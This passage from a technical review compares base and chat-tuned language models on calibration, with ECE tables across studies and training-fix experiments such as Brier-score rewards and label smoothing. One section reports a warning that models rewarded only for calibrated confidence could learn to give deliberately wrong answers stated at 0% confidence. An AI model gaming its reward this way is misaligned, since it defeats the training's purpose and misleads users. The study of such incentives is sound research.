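| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.199 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.360 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.143 |

The mean penalty is 0.158. Most of it (0.131) was already present even with the base models' prompt, and the chat format added only 0.027, so the main cause is the change in the weights. Accuracy rose in all six pairs, by 1.5 to 8.7 percentage points. Higher accuracy would normally make an overconfident model better calibrated, so confidence must have risen much more than accuracy.

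The paper probably used only 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, since fifteen of its eighteen accuracies are exact multiples of 1/285. With a sample that small, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of almost 3 points, and chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of roughly 0.05. The base models may therefore be better calibrated than the table suggests. The difference between Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B could easily be noise, but the difference between Llama and Gemma is too large to be noise.

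### How the six compare with GPT-4

The newer models' average penalty is more than twice the 0.067 that OpenAI's plot showed for GPT-4 on MMLU, but much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. OpenAI averaged over all four answer options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they did too, but their figures don't fit that description.

If a model assigns 100% probability to every answer it chooses, its ECE over all four options is half its error rate, and an overconfident model's ECE can hardly be higher. The chat-tuned Gemma 3 4B got 41.9% of the questions wrong, so its ECE should be at most about 0.21. The published figure is 0.421, almost exactly the error rate, which we would expect if the ECE covered only the chosen answers and the model was nearly always certain. The published ECEs of the other five chat-tuned models also exceed half their error rates.

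By the rough conversion used earlier, GPT-4's penalty on chosen answers was about 0.13. Three of the six newer models have a larger penalty and three have a smaller one. If the paper's description of its scoring is right after all, the relevant GPT-4 figure is 0.067, and five of the six exceed it. Either way, there is no sign among these models that the penalty had generally narrowed by 2025.

Within each family, the larger model has about half the penalty of the smaller one, or a little less. For Qwen3 and Gemma 3, this mostly reflects higher accuracy, and there is little sign that the larger models were better at recognizing when they might be wrong. If a model is overconfident throughout, adding its ECE to its accuracy gives its mean confidence. That comes to about 97% for both Qwen3 models, although the smaller was right 73% of the time and the larger 83%. Both Gemma models were at 99%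 or above. By contrast, Llama's mean confidence rose from about 86% for the 8B model to 90% for the 70B model.

The two 2025 families have a mean penalty of 0.200, against 0.076 for Llama 3.1. Size explains some of this difference, since the Llama models are larger than their counterparts, but not all of it, because Gemma 3 27B has a larger penalty than Llama 3.1 8B despite having three times as many parameters. But a single family represents the models of 2024 poorly, and other models from that year did much worse than Llama.

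### A harder test makes the penalty larger

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared base and chat-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The base models were again well calibrated, with ECEs between 0.02 and 0.07. After chat training, the ECEs ranged from 0.33 to 0.66.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat-tuned | ECE, base | ECE, chat-tuned |
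|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Gemma 3 27B, which appears in both studies, had a penalty of 0.143 on MMLU and 0.44 on the harder MMLU-Pro. The chat-tuned version's accuracy fell from 74% on MMLU to 48% on MMLU-Pro, but its mean confidence, calculated as before, fell only from about 99% to 96%. The base model's accuracy fell almost as much, from 73% to 49%, and its calibration did not worsen, so its confidence must have fallen too. The two studies used different prompts, but a difference in wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two penalties.

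This is an extreme form of the hard-easy effect, and chat training seems to have produced most of it. As a result, the same pair of models can show a modest or an enormous calibration penalty depending on the test.

### Asking the models how confident they are

Token probabilities may be an unfair measure of a chat model's beliefs, for the reasons given earlier, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured confidence in three other ways. They showed the model an answer, then either read the probability of "true", asked for a percentage, or asked it to choose from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the mean ECE over the six models. For the chat-tuned versions, the ECE depends on whether the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's.

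| Way of asking | Base | Chat-tuned, answer in assistant's turn | Chat-tuned, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Seven phrases | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

When the answer is in the assistant's turn, the penalty for percentages is 0.215, and all six pairs show a penalty. The larger models do no better here than the smaller ones. For the probability of "true", the average penalty is 0.191, mainly because of Gemma, whose two models have penalties of 0.634 and 0.275. The other four models have penalties between 0.04 and 0.09.

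The base models are also very poorly calibrated when they state their confidence as a percentage. Their mean ECE is then 0.393, about six times what they scored with token probabilities. A base model has learned to continue documents, and few documents contain a multiple-choice question followed by an accurate statement of confidence. The good calibration of base models' token probabilities does not carry over to the percentages they write.

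All these figures are higher than they would be in ordinary use, where a user normally asks only about the answer the model gave. The team asked separately about each of the four options, three of which were wrong, and the model's confidences did not have to add up to 100%. The chat-tuned models' totals averaged between roughly 198% and 315%, depending on how the team asked. A total of 315% means an average confidence of 79% in options that are right 25% of the time, which guarantees an ECE of at least 0.54. Part of the error is therefore inconsistency between the four replies.

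The team scored every percentage from 0% to 100% as a possible reply, corrected the scores for the model's general preference for certain numbers, and took the percentage with the highest corrected score. The resulting percentages are therefore also not quite what a user would see.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, asked only about the chosen answer and got a different result. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and two easier tests, ARC-Easy (school science) and CommonsenseQA. After chat training, the ECE of token probabilities rose in all nine combinations of model and test, from an average of 0.049 to 0.132. The ECE of stated confidence improved slightly, falling in six of the nine and from 0.312 to 0.247 on average.

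The benefit has a rather unflattering explanation. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated a confidence of just under 50% on all three tests, and the chat-tuned version stated just over 90%:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Base: stated confidence / accuracy | Chat-tuned: stated confidence / accuracy | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 49.2% / 82.2% | 90.4% / 82.2% | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 46.8% / 70.8% | 91.1% / 75.9% | 0.240 → 0.159 |
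| MMLU | 48.2% / 64.1% | 91.8% / 68.4% | 0.166 → 0.237 |

Both before and after chat training, the model's average confidence was nearly the same on easy and hard questions. Chat training raised that average, which put it closer to actual accuracy on easy questions and further from it on hard ones. On a test much harder than MMLU, the chat-tuned version would probably look far worse calibrated than the base model.

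The 30-model comparison by Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, found a penalty of 0.096 for stated confidence. The three studies' estimates are therefore 0.215, 0.096 and −0.065. Because the results depend so much on the test and on how models are asked for their confidence, stated confidence gives no stable baseline for judging whether later models have improved. Measurements based on token probabilities at least agree in direction.

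### Models trust an answer more when it appears as their own

The last two columns of the earlier table show the effect of moving an answer from the user's turn to the assistant's. Mean ECE rose by 0.098 for the probability of "true", 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases, while mean confidence rose by 0.158, 0.181 and 0.268 respectively. ECE rose in all 18 combinations of model and method, and 15 of the increases were statistically significant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias.

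The model was more confident in an answer placed in its own turn than in one supplied by the user, although chat-tuned models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which would have the opposite effect. The paper's explanation is that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had reason to give. That was mostly untrue in the experiment, because the team inserted all four options into the assistant's turn one after another, including the three wrong ones. The effect therefore comes from the position of the text rather than from the model having worked out the answer. The wording also differed slightly ("your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other), which may account for some of the effect.

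The same effect appeared on grade-school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, with mean increases in ECE between 0.063 and 0.181. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, a closed model, with increases of 0.077, 0.087 and 0.113 on MMLU. These are smaller than the open models' averages, but they do not measure GPT-5.2's calibration penalty because it has no public base version to compare.

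For the open models, placing the answer in the user's turn removes much of the calibration penalty on the confidence a model states when asked. The penalty falls from 0.215 to 0.036 when models give percentages, and when they use phrases, the chat-tuned models are better calibrated than their base versions. Anyone who needs a confidence estimate from a chat model can easily do this by starting a new conversation, pasting in the question and the answer, and asking how likely the answer is to be right. An ECE of 0.429 is still very poor, though, and most users will instead ask "are you sure?" in the same conversation.

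### Mixing the weights of the two versions

Since both versions of an open model have the same architecture, it is possible to average them. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier created intermediate models by interpolating between the two sets of weights. In its simplest form, with $\theta$ standing for all of a model's weights, this is

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

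so that $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model and $\lambda = 1$ the chat-tuned one. Their main results use a version that interpolates along an arc, but the simple average gave almost the same figures. It needs no further training. The next table shows Gemma 3 27B, with accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | ECE | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
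| 0 (base) | 49.4% | 0.037 | 20.3% |
| 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.219 | 51.9% |
| 0.8 | 50.6% | 0.312 | 75.6% |
| 0.9 | 49.8% | 0.341 | 77.6% |
| 1 (chat-tuned) | 47.8% | 0.478 | 80.6% |

The halfway model is more accurate than either parent and has less than half the chat-tuned model's calibration error, but it follows instructions much less reliably. The trade-off is better near the chat-tuned model, where moving from 1 to 0.9 lowers the IFEval score by three points and ECE by 0.137, almost a third of the whole penalty. A good part of the overconfidence is therefore not needed for following instructions.

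However, mixing the base model into the chat-tuned one makes it less safe. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language where higher scores are safer, the chat-tuned Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4 and its base model 43.2. At $\lambda = 0.9$, which mixes in a tenth of the base model, the score fell to 58.2, losing about two thirds of the gain from chat training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier point out that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. That is a fair answer to worries about misuse, but it doesn't much help a company that wants to offer the model to customers.

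### Using the base model to correct the chat model

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the chat model unchanged and takes only the confidence from the base model. The chat model answers a question, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens when it processes the question and answer. The team tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B on MMLU and four sets of free-text questions.

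The method also tests the penalty while holding accuracy fixed, which comparing the two models' own answers does not do. Both models' confidences refer to the same answers, so any difference in ECE must come from the confidence. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the ECE was 0.370 with the chat models' own probabilities and 0.164 with the base models'. For Llama on TriviaQA, the two figures were 0.173 and 0.031.

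Even the base models were not well calibrated on every dataset. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, Llama's ECE was 0.246 with the base model's probabilities. Averaging over tokens is probably one reason. Suppose a model gives the first token of a four-token name a probability of 30%, and each of the others 95% because they follow almost automatically. The average is 79%, but the probability of the whole name is about 26%. Averaging inflates the confidence of both base and chat-tuned models, so the difference between their ECEs on free-text questions is more trustworthy than either ECE alone.

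Tan and colleagues found that they could mostly avoid the extra compute of running a second model for every answer. They trained a linear map from the chat model's final internal state to the base model's, using questions without answer keys. Confidence computed through this map had an average ECE of 0.186, close to the base model's 0.164. A linear map can only rearrange the information in its input, so the chat-tuned model must still carry most of the information behind the base model's better-calibrated confidence.

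An earlier method from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, uses even less of the base model. It finds the single temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's on multiple-choice questions where both models choose the same option. When Tan and colleagues tried it on MMLU, it cut the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.257 to 0.070. Anthropic found something similar in 2022, when adjusting a single temperature corrected most of the miscalibration caused by RLHF. On multiple-choice questions, at least, post-training in 2024 still mostly made the probabilities too extreme but left their ranking informative.

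But a temperature fitted to one set of free-text questions did not transfer well to another. For Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary temperature scaling fitted with known answers did worse by 0.089 on average when the test questions came from a different set, while the linear map did no worse. Anthropic's single temperature may have worked across three tests because they were multiple-choice.

Borrowing the base model's confidence also has limits. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested the idea on five Qwen3 models with mathematics and trivia questions, and it did poorly compared with sampling consistency on every model and question set. These models reason at length before answering, and a base model that has never produced such text may give unreliable confidence estimates for it.

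Whether Olmo's calibration on TriviaQA improved or worsened during post-training depends on the measure. Its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. From the first stage to the last, the ECE rose from 0.163 to 0.212 for token probabilities but fell from 0.300 to 0.205 for stated confidence.

### Languages absent from the chat training

The tests described above were all in English. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used translated versions of MMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-Pro in 29. They first compared released base and instruction-tuned models and found the tuned versions more overconfident in every language, including some that were probably absent from the tuning data.

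They then fine-tuned three base models on public sets of example replies, with no preference training. On the 42-language test, the average ECE of Gemma 2 2B rose from 0.051 to 0.317 with one set of examples and to 0.185 with another. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.023 to about 0.07, and Mistral 7B from 0.041 to between 0.05 and 0.07. On the 29-language test, however, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 as its accuracy improved.

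In Yoruba, which was missing from the tuning data, accuracy did not change but confidence rose. Fine-tuning had evidently made the model more confident in general, even where it had learned nothing new. Speakers of such languages get the overconfidence without the gain in accuracy that partly offsets it in English.

The team reduced the penalty with label smoothing, a small change to the training target. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of the next token in the example towards 100%. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 spreads a tenth of the target evenly over the whole vocabulary, so training no longer rewards probabilities much above 90%. This lowered Gemma's average ECE on the 42-language test to about 0.044, slightly below the base model's, with almost no loss of accuracy and no extra data in the languages concerned. The result suggests that the penalty from this stage of training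 is avoidable, though these were small models and the experiment stopped before preference training.

### Whether newer families do better

The paired studies report different results for the same model, which shows how much their methods matter. The chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE on MMLU of 0.059 in Proskurina et al., 0.107 in Tan et al. and 0.167 in Sanz-Guerrero et al. The two teams that also tested its base model on MMLU found penalties of 0.054 and 0.100. A difference of 0.05 between an old model in one paper and a new model in another is therefore not evidence that the penalty has changed.

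Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, and they weaken the impression that the 2025 model families are worse than those from 2024. Proskurina and colleagues tested only 2024 models and found calibration penalties on MMLU of 0.169 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.211 for Mistral 7B, compared with 0.054 for Llama 3.1, which was unusually well calibrated for its year. The differences between developers are larger than any visible change between years.

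Qwen2.5, from 2024, and its successor Qwen3 come closest to a comparison of successive generations. The calibration penalty is 0.169 for Qwen2.5 7B, between 0.199 for Qwen3 4B and 0.098 for Qwen3 30B. That is about where a 7B model would fall if Alibaba's post-training affected calibration equally in both generations. But the figures come from different studies, so there could still have been a moderate change in either direction.

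Another measurement of Qwen3 on open questions comes from *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports that chat training raised the ECE of Qwen3 8B from 0.042 to 0.400 and that of Qwen3 14B from 0.066 to 0.371. The size of these increases deserves little weight, because the paper's tables contradict each other. In the main table, chat training lowers the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 45.9% to 37.9%, but in the appendix it raises accuracy on both of the question sets that make up the total. Both tables, however, show that calibration got much worse.

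In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 evaluations of base and chat-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured sampling consistency from 50 answers to each question, grouping answers with the same meaning. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of their accuracy. Many chat-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

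Among the overconfident configurations, calibration error had little relation to accuracy, except that accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that is right 80% of the time cannot be overconfident by more than 20 points. If that pattern holds for later models, the penalty will shrink on old tests as the models improve and reappear on new tests.

The studies of paired models cover several developers and sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, but the newest families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, date from 2025. None of these studies covers a long series of releases from one family or includes the base version of a leading closed model. If a developer has since changed its post-training in a way that preserves calibration, these comparisons would not show it.

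## Training experiments on the causes of overconfidence

Comparing a chat-tuned model with its base model can't show which step of post-training caused the overconfidence, because the two models differ by every step. Researchers can find out by training copies of one model in different ways. In most of these experiments, they trace the overconfidence to what the training rewards, and several teams have removed much of the miscalibration by changing what is rewarded.

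### Why predicting text produces calibration

Next-token training minimises log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, as the earlier 70/30 example showed. The slope of the loss shows how training gets there. Imagine a large group of questions that a model can't tell apart, where the text answers A to 60% of them and B to the other 40%. If the model gives A probability $p$, the slope of its average log loss is

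$$-\frac{0.6}{p} + \frac{0.4}{1-p}$$

This is negative when $p$ is below 0.6 and positive when it is above, so training moves $p$ towards 0.6 from either side.

A model can match its training text and still be miscalibrated about what is true. The model's 60% is calibrated only if A is also the true answer in 60% of cases. If many writers repeat a misconception, a model trained with log loss learns how common the misconception is. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect TruthfulQA to be an exception to their theory of why base models are calibrated. However, Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's largest base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

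### From single tokens to whole answers

Log loss scores one token at a time, and most answers can be worded in many ways, so it is not obvious that a model trained with log loss should also be calibrated about the meaning of its answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by looking for savings that a miscalibrated model would have missed. Take all the questions where the wordings of the model's favourite answer have a total probability of 70%, and suppose that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by scaling those wordings down to a total of 60% and everything else up to 40%. The average saving per question is

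$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

The team proves that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

The rest of the explanation is a conjecture with partial proofs. It assumes that pretraining makes any improvement in prediction that is easy for the model to learn. Better calibration is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. To test this, the team trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict the models' own answers to school mathematics problems. Where the add-on predicted well, the base model also tended to be well calibrated.

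The theory doesn't depend on model size, and base models with under a billion parameters were indeed well calibrated on whole answers. Step-by-step reasoning matters because a model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a small share of the samples.

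Supervised fine-tuning also minimises log loss, so under the theory a model can stay calibrated through it. The same does not follow for preference training or reinforcement learning. The team compared the Mistral 7B base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and that fine-tuned model after DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

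That is only one lineage, and training with log loss doesn't preserve calibration on every dataset. In the multilingual experiments by Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning on example replies was enough to make Gemma 2 2B badly overconfident. One possible reason is overfitting. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of image classifiers often keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise, because accuracy is still improving, and this can leave the classifiers overconfident. Several passes over a small set of example replies could also make a language model overconfident.

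### What a reward for correct answers teaches

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Like approval from raters, this reward is highest on average when the model always gives the likelier answer. The table compares the reward with log loss for the same 60/40 questions.

| Probability of answering A | Average log loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
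|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 0.984 | 0.580 |
| 99% | 1.848 | 0.598 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.600 |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this training, samples several answers to each question and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. Since A is right more often than B, the updates favour A on balance, even after its probability passes 60%. Many recipes for training reasoning models also leave out the drift penalty that limits this effect in RLHF.

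The effect on stated confidence is different, because a reward that checks only the answer is the same whether the model writes "60% sure" or "99% sure". It therefore doesn't reward reporting doubt, or directly reward hiding it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this kind of reward also gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it.

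### Reward models that favour high numbers

Preference training can directly affect the confidence a model states, because the reward model scores the whole reply, including that number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using about 3,000 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a test set that labels one reply in each pair as better. They made two copies of each reply and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the confident copy higher for 97% of the better replies and 87% of the worse ones.

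When the worse reply in each pair carried the high confidence score and the better reply the low one, ArmoRM ranked the worse reply first in 59% of pairs, compared with 8% when the replies carried no scores. The bias varies a lot between reward models. Tulu 2 7B, a DPO-trained model that can also serve as a reward model, scored the confident copy higher only about 59% of the time.

To see what this does to a chat model, Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with ordinary PPO and with two altered forms. PPO-M first retrains the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on good replies, and the reverse on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the reply, obtains a score $r$ for what is left, and compares it with a running average $\bar{r}$. If $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward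 is

$$r + 2\,(r-\bar{r})\,(s-0.5)$$

If the model stated 90% confidence, a reply that scores 1 point above average therefore gains 0.8 points, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8. Neither method needs an answer key.

The next table averages stated-confidence ECE and accuracy over six question sets, each run once with direct answers and once with step-by-step reasoning.

| Training | Llama 3 8B: ECE | Llama 3 8B: accuracy | Mistral 7B: ECE | Mistral 7B: accuracy |
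|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.387 | 54.9% | 0.369 | 58.5% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.355 | 59.2% | 0.369 | 59.5% |
| Ordinary PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.403 | 58.8% | 0.373 | 59.6% |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 60.2% | 0.299 | 59.6% |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 59.7% | 0.324 | 59.7% |

The paper describes ordinary PPO as making calibration worse, but in its own results Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons as its accuracy improved. The training prompts for ordinary PPO never included a request for a confidence level, so the reward model rarely had one to score.

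The third row is better evidence. The reward model stayed the same, but a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included a request to state confidence. Llama's ECE rose to 0.403, with almost no change in accuracy. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, puts its mean stated confidence at about 99%, up from 95% after ordinary PPO. On some question sets the AUROC was exactly 0.5, so stated confidence no longer helped to identify mistakes. PPO-M used the same prompts with the corrected reward model, and Llama's ECE was 0.315. So the reward model's bias raised stated confidence, at least for Llama. Mistral showed hardly any rise in the third row, though it also benefited from the correction.

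Neither method reduced accuracy, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. Applying the same correction to DPO cut Mistral's average ECE from 0.362 to 0.224, but ordinary DPO on the same extra data also lowered it, to 0.283.

The models were still very overconfident, and a flaw in PPO-C may contribute to this. Its reward is linear in $s$, so a model maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% when the expected score is above average and 0% when it is below average. This encourages the model to separate good answers from bad ones, but not to state intermediate confidence such as 60%.

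### Supervised and reinforcement training side by side

Two studies with authors from Amazon compared training methods on Qwen3 models. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) further trained the chat-tuned Qwen3 4B in three ways, using the same data and number of steps. On four classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen label. On three free-answer tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The figures are averages over the seven tasks.

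| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and GRPO barely changed AUROC. Only DPO's discrimination got worse, although the paper's summary states that both methods made confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECEs to better accuracy, which could explain most of GRPO's improvement but not all of DPO's. The solid result is that supervised fine-tuning did far better than either method.

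The original model's confidence was nearly all-or-nothing. On trivia questions, only about 6% of its answers had a confidence between 10% and 90%. After supervised fine-tuning, about 82% did. This matters for a system that looks up documents only when the model is unsure. With the original model, changing the confidence threshold barely changed how often the system searched. With the fine-tuned model, the system could get 95% of the possible gain in accuracy while searching on 58% of the questions.

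The effect of supervised fine-tuning on accuracy depended on which solutions the team used. Training on the reference solutions from a set of mathematics problems lowered accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. The team also trained the model on the same seven tasks they tested, including the questions about whether its answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how well the repair works on new tasks.

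Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, did test that. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation, where the model decides whether a prompt is safe. They then tested each model on the same kind of data and on a second set from elsewhere. Averaged over the three sizes and four test sets, the results were:

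| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.2% | 0.063 |
| GRPO | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with a calibration term | 86.3% | 0.085 |

GRPO again lowered ECE by about as much as it raised accuracy, while nearly all confidences stayed close to 100%. Supervised fine-tuning improved calibration much more, including on the unfamiliar test sets, but its accuracy was about three points lower than GRPO's.

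The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the GRPO models reasoned before they answered and the fine-tuned models answered at once. Reasoning itself pushed the final token's probability towards 100%. In 95% or more of the sampled answers, depending on the model and dataset, the starting models gave the final decision a probability above 99%. When the researchers replaced the reasoning on one question with reasoning from another that led to the opposite label, the decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision also had a probability close to 100%. The final token thus follows from the conclusion already reached in the reasoning. GRPO can't lower the token's probability by rewarding good samples, because the model almost never produces a sample with a less confident decision.

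Yaldiz and colleagues therefore added a separate term for that token. If the answer is right, the term pushes the answer's probability towards 100%. If it is wrong, the term pushes the probabilities of all the options towards an even split. This kept GRPO's average accuracy and cut its calibration error by over a third, although the 4B model's accuracy on the commonsense questions used in training fell by 2.7 points.

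The term still favours some overconfidence. With two options and an answer that is right 60% of the time, the average target is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, so the best-scoring confidence is 80%. The team deliberately accepted this kind of limit because a probability below an even split could make the model write a different decision from the one its reasoning had reached.

### Repairing a model after preference training

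Many people who want better calibration have access only to the finished chat model. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the calibration of four finished chat models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, by briefly fine-tuning them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers.

They trace the overconfidence to what they call preference collapse, in which preference training pushes the model's probabilities beyond people's actual preferences. They argue that the effect spreads to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. Training on questions with answers mostly reduces the model's confidence in the wrong letters.

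On new questions from the same sources, average ECE fell from 0.174 to 0.045 and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 60.0%. On ARC-Challenge, a science test left out of training, ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.042. Adjusting a single temperature, the repair Anthropic used in 2022, reduced ECE on the same-source questions only to between 0.06 and 0.11. The models did about as well as before in comparisons of their chat replies.

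A more intensive version, which also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, raised in-domain accuracy to between 60% and 85%, but left ECE between 0.047 and 0.099. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a limit beyond which higher accuracy makes calibration somewhat worse. Most of the extra accuracy did not carry over to ARC-Challenge, where the two versions scored about the same. The study used only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether the repair works for free text.

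### Rewarding honest percentages

Damani and colleagues changed the reward during reinforcement learning instead. Their model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is one point for a right answer minus the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

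$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

In the last form, any gap between $q$ and $p$ reduces the reward, so the best confidence is $q = p$. The reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the most probable answer, so the model should also give that answer. In the 60/40 example, the average reward is 0.36 for answering A with 60% confidence, 0.20 for answering A with 100% confidence, and 0.16 for answering B with 40% confidence.

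Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while a calibrated 60% on answer A would bring an average penalty of 0.24. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models in particular might learn to give wrong answers this way. Log loss also rewards calibrated probabilities, but it can't replace the Brier term. With log loss, a calibrated 60% would score $0.6 - 0.673 = -0.073$ on average, less than the zero for a wrong answer at 0% confidence. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed one point.

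The team trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had reason to be unsure. The other six tests covered trivia, science, commonsense and mathematics.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: ECE |
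|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the model's stated confidence rose to about 100% under the ordinary reward, but ECE still fell because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. The Brier term removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

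Its benefit was smaller on unfamiliar tasks, where the ECE of 0.21 was still poor. The model also wrote longer replies, averaging 249 tokens instead of 92, because it was instructed to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number. Most of the benefit didn't depend on that analysis. Without it, the model used 113 tokens and had an ECE of 0.09. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model only reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

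### Models that rarely write a low number

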